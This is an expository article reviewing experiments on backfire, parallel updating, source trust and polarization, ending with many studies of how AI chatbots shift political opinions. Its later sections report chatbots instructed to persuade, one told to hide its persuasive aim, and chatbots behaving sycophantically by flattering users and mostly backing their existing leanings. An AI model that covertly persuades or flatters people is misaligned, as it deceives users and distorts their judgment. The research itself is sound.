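| Measure | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much more convincing they found the study showing deterrence | +3.2 | −2.2 | +4.1 | −2.2 |
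| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |
| Reported change in belief that it deters crime | +1.4 | −1.8 | +2.8 | −3.5 |

Judged by these reports, people polarized even more than in 1979. But comparing the randomly assigned groups shows no sign that the two sides moved in opposite directions. People who read the two conflicting studies ended up more confident in deterrence than people who read two inconclusive ones, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale among supporters and 0.30 among opponents, though the supporters' shift could be due to chance.

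The effect was larger when both studies agreed. Among both supporters and opponents, reading two studies in favour of deterrence raised belief in it by about one point compared with reading two against it.

Attitudes changed less evenly. The same switch in evidence raised support for the death penalty by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, so the gap between them was almost half a point wider when both studies favoured deterrence. Many opponents were already near the bottom of the scale, so their support had little room to fall in response to studies against deterrence. People who oppose the death penalty on principle may also care less about whether it deters crime.

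### Gun control and the minimum wage

Guess and Coppock ran their gun control experiment on a nationally representative sample of 2,122 people in June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. One group saw graphs from an invented study in which US states with stricter gun laws had fewer gun deaths and assaults. A second group saw graphs showing the reverse, and a third saw none.

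The graphs barely changed people's answers to four questions about specific policies. The researchers also asked whether people supported stricter gun laws in general. Among initial supporters, the unfavourable graphs lowered support by 7 or 8 percentage points, from 93%. Among opponents, they lowered it by 2 or 3 points, which could be chance. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is only suggestive. Still, supporters moved towards the evidence against their view, whereas backfire would have increased their support.

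In the minimum wage experiment, 1,169 people each watched two videos. The table shows how watching two videos on the same side, rather than one on each side, changed people's preferred minimum wage (in dollars per hour) and their support for a rise (on a seven-point scale).

| View before the videos | Preferred wage after two videos for a rise | Preferred wage after two against | Support after two for a rise | Support after two against |
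|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | +$0.60 | −$0.70 | +0.77 | −0.13 |
| Moderates | +$1.51 | −$0.93 | +0.55 | −0.66 |
| Supporters | +$1.40 | −$1.70 | +0.35 | −0.48 |

All three groups moved in the direction of the videos, although the −0.13 is too small to distinguish from zero. After watching the videos in favour, opponents moved least in dollars but most on the seven-point scale. One likely reason is that supporters who saw a video on each side already averaged 6.3 out of 7, so they had little room to rise.

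Support did become more spread out in one comparison. Its standard deviation was 2.1 points among people who watched two opposing videos with older presenters, compared with 1.6 among people who watched neutral videos about wage law. When the opposing videos had younger presenters, it was also 1.6. Backfire could increase spread, but so could a video that moves everyone in the same direction and some people further than others.

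Across the three experiments, Guess and Coppock estimated 24 effects on supporters and opponents, and 23 were in the direction of the evidence. The exception, among supporters of gun control, was tiny and well within the range of chance. Only 11 of the 24 were statistically significant, so the overall pattern is stronger evidence than most of the individual results.

### Disliking evidence and still being moved by it

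Guess and Coppock did reproduce one of the main findings from 1979, that people rate evidence against their own views as weaker. Lord and colleagues called this *biased assimilation*. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, a meta-analysis by Ditto (2018), found that it is common across the political spectrum.

Researchers often assumed that people who rate evidence this way must become more polarized. Edwards (1996), for example, treats the polarization reported in 1979 as a logical consequence of the ratings. Taber and Lodge's *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* reported that when people uncritically accepted arguments they agreed with and attacked opposing ones, this made their attitudes more extreme, especially among those with strong views.

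The repeat of the death penalty study contradicts that assumption. Among supporters, each study against deterrence lowered belief in it by 0.36 points, while each study in favour raised it by only 0.12. Among opponents, each study in favour raised belief by 0.31 points and each study against lowered it by 0.20. On average, both groups moved more in response to the studies they found less convincing. The limits of the scale may partly explain this, but even evidence that someone considers poor can shift their belief slightly, and most of these experiments found only small shifts.

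Coppock illustrates the difference with an imaginary Thanksgiving dinner at which a conservative uncle lectures a progressive relative about immigration. Her liking for him then falls from 90 to 8 out of 100, but her support for border security spending rises from 20 to 25 because some of his points were new to her. By the same reasoning, a chatbot user who gives an answer a thumbs-down may still have changed their mind because of it.

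### Persuasion in parallel

Coppock argues from experiments like these that people with opposing politics respond to information in parallel. The strong form of this claim is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone. He accepts that this is easy to disprove, because a large enough experiment will detect a difference between, say, 3 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans. The weak form is that information doesn't move one group towards its conclusion and another away from it. His book covers 23 survey experiments, some his own and others repeats or reanalyses of earlier work, and finds no case of backfire.

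In one of his own experiments, people read a newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, argued for a flat income tax. In a sample of 860 people recruited online, the article raised support for the tax on a seven-point scale by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. In a sample of 518 policy professionals, such as political staffers and journalists, it raised support by 0.52 points among Republicans and 0.29 among Democrats. This is parallel updating only in the loose sense that both parties moved towards the article's conclusion. Republicans moved about twice as far, which widened the gap between the parties.

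Effects are usually small. Coppock estimates a typical effect at about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and it shrinks within days. Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck also tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on about 34,000 people in 59 experiments. The advertisements had small average effects on how people rated the candidates and whom they planned to vote for, and these effects were similarly small among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

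The claim covers facts and arguments but not group cues, which are messages about who supports what. When voters learn that Republicans in Congress back a bill, Republican voters tend to support it more and Democratic voters tend to support it less.

### What the averages leave open

Guess and Coppock acknowledge that their method can't rule out backfire. If a group's average moves the wrong way, some of its members must have backfired, but some may also have backfired when the average moves the right way. Suppose an answer raises support by half a point for 70% of shop owners and lowers it by half a point for the other 30%. The average rises by 0.2 points even though 30% of the owners backfired.

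Researchers can look for hidden backfire by checking whether opinions have become more spread out. Opinions in the death penalty experiment had not clearly done so, but this check can easily miss backfire. If the owners' opinions started with a standard deviation of 2, and their reactions were unrelated to their starting views, the mixture above would raise the standard deviation only to about 2.05. The standard errors on the spread of attitudes in the death penalty experiment were between 0.07 and 0.09, too large to detect such a change.

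Guess and Coppock also used a statistical model to predict each person's reaction from their characteristics. The model predicted that 93% of people would move in the right direction after favourable information and 77% after unfavourable information. None of the predicted movements in the wrong direction was distinguishable from zero. According to the *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, rerunning the model raises the 93% to about 98% or more. However, the model can only detect backfire related to characteristics the researchers measured, such as party or age.

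Parallel movement also does not bring groups closer together. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), five political scientists discuss Coppock's book. Diana Mutz asks how the book can offer hope of consensus if opposing sides never converge. Jamie Druckman replies that when everyone moves together, the original gaps largely remain. John Sides adds that if one party moves two or three times as far as the other, the gap may grow or shrink, with very different political consequences.

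The experiments also gave people the same information, which rarely happens in everyday life. Andrew Little notes in the discussion that people who respond identically to information can still grow further apart in their views if what they see differs. He therefore sees no contradiction between Coppock's results and the widening gap between American parties on many issues.

The results also do not rule out motivated reasoning. Druckman points out that Coppock did not measure people's motives or try to change them. Little, who builds mathematical models of motivated reasoning, thinks it usually weakens the effect of evidence without reversing it. If so, motivated reasoning could make people move more slowly towards an unwelcome conclusion, and experiments that looked only for backfire would not detect it.

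### Why false beliefs last without backfire

Many people still hold beliefs that fact-checkers have repeatedly shown to be false. Brendan Nyhan, co-author of the 2010 experiments, no longer thinks backfire is the reason. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) argues that later research and media coverage exaggerated how general and important his finding was. He thinks corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, but the improvement often fades, or politicians and media outlets counteract it by repeating the false claim.

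## How trust in the AI changes what an answer does

How much weight readers give an answer depends partly on who they think is behind it. If the warehouse worker trusts a chatbot and the shop owner suspects it of taking sides, they can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same sentence about job losses, even if they started with the same view.

### An honest source and a hostile one

Suppose a chatbot tells its readers that a wage rise would eliminate hardly any jobs. An honest chatbot reports the truth 90% of the time, and a hostile one reports the opposite of the truth 90% of the time. If a reader thinks there is a probability *h* that this chatbot is honest, the chance of getting this report is:

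if the claim is true: 0.9 × *h* + 0.1 × (1 − *h*)

if the claim is false: 0.1 × *h* + 0.9 × (1 − *h*)

If a reader thinks the chatbot is 80% likely to be honest, the probability that it would report the claim as true is 0.74 if the claim is true and 0.26 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 2.8, so the reader's confidence in the claim rises from 50% to 74%. If a reader thinks the chatbot is only 30% likely to be honest, the probabilities are 0.34 and 0.66, and confidence falls from 50% to 34%. Two perfect Bayesians can therefore move in opposite directions, because the chatbot's honesty affects its report without affecting whether the claim is true, just as blood sugar affected the cholesterol test.

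A reader moves the wrong way only if they think the chatbot is more likely to be hostile than honest. Many people who distrust AI think something milder, for instance that it makes things up. The table shows what happens if a reader thinks the chatbot is either honest or answering at random.

| What the reader thinks of the chatbot | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| 80% likely honest, 20% likely hostile | 50% | 74% |
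| 30% likely honest, 70% likely hostile | 50% | 34% |
| 30% likely honest, 70% likely random | 50% | 62% |
| Certainly random | 50% | 50% |

This milder distrust weakens an answer's effect but doesn't reverse it. The same is true when a reader thinks the chatbot would have given this answer whatever the truth was.

An answer can also change how much people trust its source, and a chatbot can lose one group's trust even if all its answers are true. Suppose the owner and the worker both think the chatbot is 80% likely to be honest, but the owner is only 10% confident in the claim while the worker is 90% confident. After reading the answer, the owner's confidence in the claim rises to 24%, but his trust in the chatbot falls to 47%. The worker's confidence rises to 96% and her trust to 95%. If the chatbot then answers a question on which the owner has no view, his confidence in that answer will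 fall from 50% to 47%.

### Warning people that ChatGPT is against their party

This model represents an answer only as a verdict. Real answers also contain facts and arguments, which readers can judge for themselves, so distrust of the AI may matter less in practice.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this on 2,144 Americans. Each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. They each discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT over three exchanges. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to persuade participants of the economists' view without making anything up.

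People were randomly assigned to one of four groups before the chat. The first read nothing, and the second read that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of a side. The third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth read the same claim, along with details of political donations and remarks by Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and saw a photo of him with a politician from that party.

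Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read no warning, by 0.93 among those who read the shorter party warning, and by 0.86 among those who read the longer one. The longer party warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The general warning made almost no difference. Without a warning, 34% of people gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22% of those who read the longer party warning.

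The 28% may be an underestimate. The researchers picked people who agreed with a mistaken belief, and some of them would probably have given a milder reply the second time even without a chat. If that accounts for 0.2 points of the fall in each group, the longer warning cut persuasion from 1.0 points to 0.66, or by 34%. People who read that ChatGPT was against their party would still have moved a good deal towards the economists' view.

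In the model above, a small loss of trust can reduce an answer's effect by 28%. If a reader's estimate of the chance that the chatbot is honest falls from 80% to just under 72%, its answer raises their confidence by about 17 points instead of 24. The answer would lower their confidence only if that estimate fell below 50%.

People who read the longer warning also wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT, though they were not clearly more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning, but people who update their beliefs in a Bayesian way might also argue more if they doubted the source.

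The warning had a somewhat larger effect on Democrats than on Republicans, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party when there was no warning, but about equally likely when there was one.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as an AI, though almost everyone had realised this anyway. A third group had a different reason for suspicion because they also saw the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for the policy and hide that it was trying to persuade. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

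People in the third group knew the chatbot would favour the policy whatever the truth was, so they learned nothing from its support. Their views probably shifted because some of its facts and arguments were new to them and seemed convincing in their own right.

### Fact-checks from the other side

Readers can also infer a chatbot's politics from the news outlets it cites. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested a left-leaning fact-checking chatbot that searched outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and a right-leaning one that searched outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each headline, and rated their trust in the headline again. In the first experiment everyone used both chatbots, and in the second people chose one.

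When the chatbots were right, trust in true headlines rose by about one point and trust in false ones fell by about 0.8. Both changes occurred even when the chatbot's politics differed from the reader's. The chatbot's politics made no clear difference for false headlines. But trust in true headlines that favoured the other side rose less when the chatbot's politics seemed far from the reader's than when they seemed only moderately far. This may be because a conservative, for example, suspects that a left-leaning chatbot would confirm good news for Democrats whether or not it was true.

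The chatbots' mistakes also influenced people. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about a point. But both chatbots were right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline, and they had to cite professional fact-checkers where possible. If political bias distorted more of a chatbot's verdicts, people on the other side might stop trusting it sooner.

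Well-known AI products can have political reputations. *@Grok Is This True?* describes an experiment in which 1,592 Americans saw fact-checks from Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, or from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Overall, the fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when people knew which AI had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that Grok's fact-checks backfired with either party.

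### Endorsements, party leaders and information

Research on human sources helps explain when a political reputation matters. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, ran ten experiments on 85,191 Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic. In October 2020, before a vaccine was available, they asked people whether they would take one and told some of them who had endorsed it. President Trump's endorsement lowered the share who said they would by 9 points on average, though it raised the share among strong Republicans while lowering it among Democrats. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, a senior government scientist, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties.

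Information had similar effects on people in both parties or no clear effect on either. In 2022, a message about an expected winter surge and the benefits of boosters raised the share of people who intended to get one by 8 points, with similar increases in both parties. Earlier messages about how contagious the virus had become made no clear difference in either party. The researchers did not register their analyses in advance, and in two of the five information experiments they could not rule out a 10-point gap between the parties' reactions.

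Endorsements don't always polarize, and Trump's was the only one that clearly pushed the parties apart. In spring 2021, endorsements from Joe Biden and Barack Obama each lowered vaccination intentions by about 10 points among unvaccinated people, apparently including Democrats. When the researchers told people only that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, recommended a particular mask rule, support for the rule rose by 6 points in both parties. That message contained no argument, so people must have been responding to the source. A source can evidently move both parties in the same direction if neither sees it as belonging to the other side.

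A party leader's position can move people's opinions away from an argument without making the argument less effective. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested this on 24 issues in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. They surveyed more than 5,000 Trump and Biden voters in September 2021 (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*). For each issue, people learned their leader's position, read an argument against it, did both or did neither. For example, some Trump voters read that waterboarding rarely produces reliable intelligence, and some of these voters also learned that Trump supported waterboarding.

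Leaders' positions often changed people's views more than the arguments did, but the arguments worked about equally well whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader's position lowers support for a policy by 0.5 points and an argument raises it by 0.3. People who see both end up 0.3 points higher than people who see only the leader's position, but 0.2 points lower than people who see neither. Comparing them only with people who see neither would make the argument seem to have backfired. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, repeated the analysis with extra checks and reached the same results.

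The warnings about ChatGPT did weaken its arguments, probably because they cast doubt on the source. The Trump voters who read about waterboarding had learned that Trump disagreed with the argument, but nothing that made its author seem less honest. A Bayesian would treat a leader's position as a second piece of evidence with its own likelihood ratio, whereas doubt about the source makes the argument itself weaker evidence.

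People's trust in a messenger can vary much more than their opinions do. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans trusted a messenger from their own party about 1.0 points more than one from the other party, and Democrats about 1.3 points more. In each party, support for the technology differed by only about 0.4 points between the two messengers.

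### A chatbot that claims to belong to a party

A person's party and opinions usually go together, so it is hard to tell which one others are reacting to. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot to separate the two. They had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each choose a political issue and write down their opinion on it. The chatbot then presented itself as a supporter of either their party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with their opinion.

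The researchers compared the results with those for a chatbot that shared both the person's party and their opinion. A chatbot from the other party that agreed with people narrowed the gap between how warmly they felt towards the two parties by 5.3 points, on a scale from 0 to 100. It also narrowed the distance they saw between the parties on the issue by 9.6 points. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them had smaller effects, of 3.1 and 4.6 points. But people's own positions on the issue did not become more or less extreme. When the researchers asked again at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had gone.

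This experiment shows that a chatbot's apparent politics can change how people see the parties without changing their views on policy. People apparently took the chatbot as evidence of what a party's supporters are like, even though it was an AI playing a part. Company chatbots don't normally claim to belong to a party, so the experiment doesn't show how people react to a product they only suspect of leaning left or right.

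### If people come to see AI products as partisan

Few people seem to have strong views yet about the politics of particular AI companies. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (May 2026), most respondents knew too little about the companies to tell them apart. That may change, because President Trump has called AI "woke" and issued an order against such bias in the AI the federal government uses, and some left-wing activists are urging people to give up ChatGPT.

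If a product gains a reputation for favouring Democrats, its answers could widen the gap between the parties even if they persuade members of both. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned members of each party that the AI was biased against their side, so both were less persuaded. If only Republicans distrusted the product, and this weakened its effect on them as much as the longer warning did, an answer that moved Democrats by 1.20 points would move Republicans by 0.86. Parties that started level would end up about a third of a point apart. Republicans might also use the product less, since the longer warning made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

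People may also choose products that seem to share their politics. When He and colleagues let people choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that X users who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the reverse is true of those who ask Perplexity.

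This can bring the parties closer or drive them apart, depending on whether the products give the same answers. The table uses the earlier model, with everyone starting at 50% confidence. Readers think a product is 80% likely to be honest if they trust it and 30% likely if they distrust it.

| What people read | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product that only Democrats trust | 74% | 34% | 40 points |
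| Separate trusted products that agree | 74% | 74% | 0 points |
| Separate trusted products that contradict each other | 74% | 26% | 48 points |

Grok and Perplexity agreed on 53% of the X posts that both checked. On 14%, one rated the claim true and the other false.

A product's reputation may also be a poor guide to its answers. Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI, but Americans who judged the answers of the major models of late summer 2025 to contentious political questions rated Grok the most left-wing, according to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. A Republican who trusted Grok because of its reputation could therefore have moved further left after reading its answer than after reading the same words from a product they distrusted.

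## Who moves when people read or talk to an AI

The experiments on trust mostly changed what people believed about an AI. Experiments that compare different answers, or an answer with no answer, show more directly whose views an AI changes. Those with fixed texts are the simplest, because everyone in a group reads the same words.

### Summaries of little-known events

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, gave 1,912 Americans short summaries of the 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to the first university departments of ethnic studies. Some people read text from Wikipedia. The rest read a default summary, one with a liberal slant or one with a conservative slant, all written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The three AI versions were all factually accurate but differed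 in framing and emphasis.

Readers then gave their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Their average was 3.47 after the Wikipedia text, 3.57 after the default AI summaries, 3.67 after the liberal ones and 3.36 after the conservative ones. The table shows how far each kind of reader moved compared with similar people who read Wikipedia.

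| AI summary | Liberal readers | Moderate readers | Conservative readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Liberal slant | +0.21 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Conservative slant | no clear effect | no clear effect | −0.17 |

The liberal summaries moved all three groups by almost the same amount, which is parallel updating in the strong sense. The conservative summaries moved conservatives further away from everyone else. Liberals did not move the other way, so this was not backfire. A further statistical analysis strongly favoured the conclusion that the conservative summaries had no effect on liberals.

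The default summaries shifted average opinion by 0.1 points across the full sample but had no clear effect in any single group. Each group was much smaller, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size within it, although the further analysis moderately favoured no effect in each. This is decent evidence that an ordinary AI summary can shift opinion slightly, but it doesn't show whose opinion shifted.

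Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative summaries may have been less persuasive because GPT-4o leans liberal. It tended to give a liberal slant to a wide range of similar events even when not asked to, and an instruction to write conservatively may have conflicted with that tendency. Liberals may also have been harder to persuade on these issues, whoever wrote the text.

In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Dolan (2026) reports that the researchers chose obscure events because people have few fixed opinions about them. Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, thinks summaries of the 11 September 2001 attacks would probably have had no effect. If he is right, an answer about the minimum wage should move the retired teacher, who has never thought about it, more than the worker or the shop owner.

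### Voters who talked to a partisan chatbot

In several larger experiments, researchers told an AI to persuade people in conversation. The effects are probably bigger than those of ordinary answers, but these experiments had enough participants to compare groups.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters a little over 2 points towards Trump.

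The paper's supplement tests this difference by comparing people randomly assigned to different chatbots. It measures preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). Among people who started one standard deviation closer to Trump than average, those who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 3.7 points closer to Trump than those who talked to the pro-Harris one. Among people who started one standard deviation closer to Harris than average, the difference was 2.1 points. Chance alone would produce a contrast this large about 4% of the time.

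By the same figures, these two kinds of voter would end up about 82 points apart if they all talked to the pro-Harris chatbot and about 83 points apart if they all talked to the pro-Trump one. Whichever chatbot they all used, both kinds of voter would shift in the same direction, and the distance between them would stay almost the same.

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland. In the standard version of each, switching from one candidate's chatbot to the other's changed preferences by about 10 points. The effect was again somewhat larger among people who preferred the right-wing candidate, but the difference wasn't clear enough to rule out chance in either country.

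Who moved also depended on what people were asked. Each chatbot mostly changed the candidate preferences of the other candidate's supporters, but it made its own candidate's supporters more likely to say they would vote. Trump supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.2 points higher after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot than after talking to the pro-Harris one, and Harris supporters rated theirs 2.1 points higher after talking to the pro-Harris one. When the researchers asked how people would vote that day, each chatbot gained its candidate roughly as many votes among supporters as among opponents. Asking only about preference would have missed most of the effect on supporters.

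In another experiment, the AI talked with people about a Massachusetts ballot question on legalising psychedelic drugs. It argued for a yes vote with strong opponents and for a no vote with strong supporters. Control groups had no such conversation. Support rose by 14.8 points out of 100 among the opponents and fell by 5.6 among the supporters. Both groups had nearly the whole scale to move along, so lack of room doesn't explain the difference. But only 99 opponents and 209 supporters took part, and chance could just about explain a difference this large.

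The researchers also searched their data for other characteristics that predicted who would move. In Canada, trust in AI was the most important, and effects were larger among people who trusted it more. In Poland, age was the most important, and effects were smaller among older people. Neither result is firm, because the researchers did not plan these searches in advance and the most important characteristic differed between the two countries. The Canadian result does fit the experiments in which warnings about bias weakened ChatGPT's influence.

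### People who start out disagreeing

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is the largest of these studies. In it, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political positions. The AI moved people an average of 9.4 points out of 100 towards the assigned position, and 15.2 points among those who had initially disagreed with it. If those who disagreed were half of the sample, the others moved about 3.6 points on average.

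This is probably partly because people who already agreed had less room to rise on the scale. When an answer argues for one side and that side's opponents move the most, the two sides end up closer together. But the newspaper article on the flat tax widened the gap between the parties.

A fixed message produced most of the effect of a conversation. A 200-word message moved people by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 when a larger model, GPT-4.5, wrote it. Conversations with the same models moved people by a further 2.9 and 3.6 points, respectively. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which conversations did no better than a single basic argument.

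Giving the AI information about the person it was talking to moved people only 0.4 points more on average. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as support for theories in which people differ only a little in how they respond to messages. But tailoring can help only if different people need different messages. If a shop owner is harder to persuade than a teacher whatever the chatbot says, tailoring gains nothing, even though the same answer affects the two unequally.

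Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, studied 19,145 Americans in two experiments. In the second, with 6,157 people, a chatbot argued against each person's view on either raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour or letting immigrants who are in the country illegally pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. The table shows the share of people each model persuaded, in percentage points, compared with people who had no such conversation.

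| Model | Opponents, after arguments for the policy | Supporters, after arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

With every model, opponents moved about twice as far as supporters. The measure may exaggerate the difference, because it records only which side people are on. A firm supporter of the $15 wage who went from "strongly agree" to "agree" would count as unmoved.

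### Why conservatives might move more

Democrats tend to favour both proposals, so the opponents were mostly on the right. Three American experiments therefore had similar results. In one, conservatives moved left after a liberal history summary, while liberals did not move right after a conservative one. In another, Trump supporters moved further than Harris supporters, and in the third, opponents of the two proposals moved further than supporters.

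These results don't prove that conservatives are easier to persuade, because the two sides in each experiment responded to different texts, and the models may argue better for liberal positions. Chen and colleagues add that the result could come from the issues they chose or from the website where they recruited participants, since conservatives who sign up there may not be typical. Researchers could test whether the AI's writing is responsible by adding conservative arguments written by people. If those moved liberals and the AI's did not, the AI's arguments would be the more likely cause.

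The direction of change also depends on whether people already disagree with the AI. In an early study from 2024, people talked to GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, about climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement. People with minority opinions on these topics had worse experiences with the chatbot than others did, yet their views moved more, which is another case of people changing their minds despite disliking what they read. Some of the larger shift may be because they had more room to move, or because extreme answers tend to become less extreme when people are asked again.

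### Open discussion with no side to take

People who consult a chatbot about politics usually want to think an issue through, and the chatbot has not been told to persuade them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared conversations of this kind with *deliberative polls*, in which a random sample of citizens answer questions about policies, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then answer the questions again.

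The researchers took 65 proposals from four such polls, on subjects including taxes, climate, voting and how chatbots should behave. They asked 4,088 Americans for their views on some of these proposals before and after a conversation with one of six AI models. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals with the AI, and the rest, the control group, talked to it about travel. The researchers gave the models almost no instructions, and the suggested opening message asked the chatbot to help the person explore their own views.

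On average, the conversations moved opinion on the proposals in much the same way as deliberation had. Proposals that gained support among citizens who deliberated also tended to gain support among people who talked to the AI. This held when people were grouped by party and by starting view. Opinion changes in the control group did not resemble those from deliberation. The six models had similar effects, even though participants rated some much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

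But on a scale from 0 to 10, the spread of opinion rose after the AI conversations by 0.11 on the political proposals and by 0.10 on those about chatbots, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans widened by 0.03 points after the AI conversations, a change well within the range of chance. It had shrunk by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls.

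Since the party gap barely changed, almost all the extra spread must have come from within the parties. Suppose, with invented starting figures, that the spread was 3.0 and the parties were 2.0 points apart. Widening the gap by 0.03 would raise the spread by only about 0.005, compared with the observed 0.1. People without a view may have settled on different sides, or the conversations may have strengthened what each person already thought. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible cause, though they did not test it, because a chatbot may tell people what they want to hear more often than a human opponent would.

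### Flattering advice that drew choices together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the effect of sycophancy directly in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30. Some had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill, and others depended on preferences, such as how much money to share with a stranger. Before each decision, people said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after talking to one of two chatbots. One had a style like ChatGPT's, and the other was instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning.

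Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, and it tended to agree with people and flatter them in all 30 tasks. The researchers asked 249 experts what such a chatbot would do, and 82% predicted it would push people with opposite leanings further apart.

Talking to the chatbot made the choices of people with opposite leanings converge. The researchers measured choices in standard deviations to combine tasks with different scales. Without a chatbot, people who leaned towards a higher choice ended up 1.03 standard deviations above people who leaned towards a lower one. Talking to the chatbot lowered the first group's choices by 0.113 and raised the second group's by 0.103, so the gap shrank by 0.216, or about a fifth.

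The estimates suggested convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the evidence was reasonably clear in only ten. The clearest divergence was in how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, and even that result was borderline. Convergence was stronger among people who used AI at least once a week, so regular chatbot users did not seem especially vulnerable to flattery, at least in these tasks.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the person's leaning, and the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. Sycophancy therefore did push people towards their original leanings, but with the ordinary chatbot it was outweighed by something else, which Conlon and Schwardmann think was information. Somebody who leans towards sharing a lot of money has probably overlooked some reasons to share less, so even one such reason from a mostly supportive chatbot can change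 their choice. The ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate in the tasks with correct answers.

The size of the effect depends partly on three tasks that each had only two options. If the conversation merely made some people choose more randomly, their choices in these tasks could only flip, which would look like convergence. When the researchers replaced those choices with people's certainty about the better option, the overall effect fell from about 0.21 to 0.134. Random choices are unlikely to explain the remaining effect, because they would have made people less accurate.

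### Why the results differ

| | *DeliberationBench* | *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* |
|---|---|---|
| What people gave | Opinions on policies | Decisions, often with money at stake |
| Measure | Spread of everyone's opinions | Gap between people with opposite leanings |
| Comparison | Before and after, and a chat about travel | No chat |
| Result | Spread rose by about 0.1 points | Gap fell by 0.216 standard deviations |

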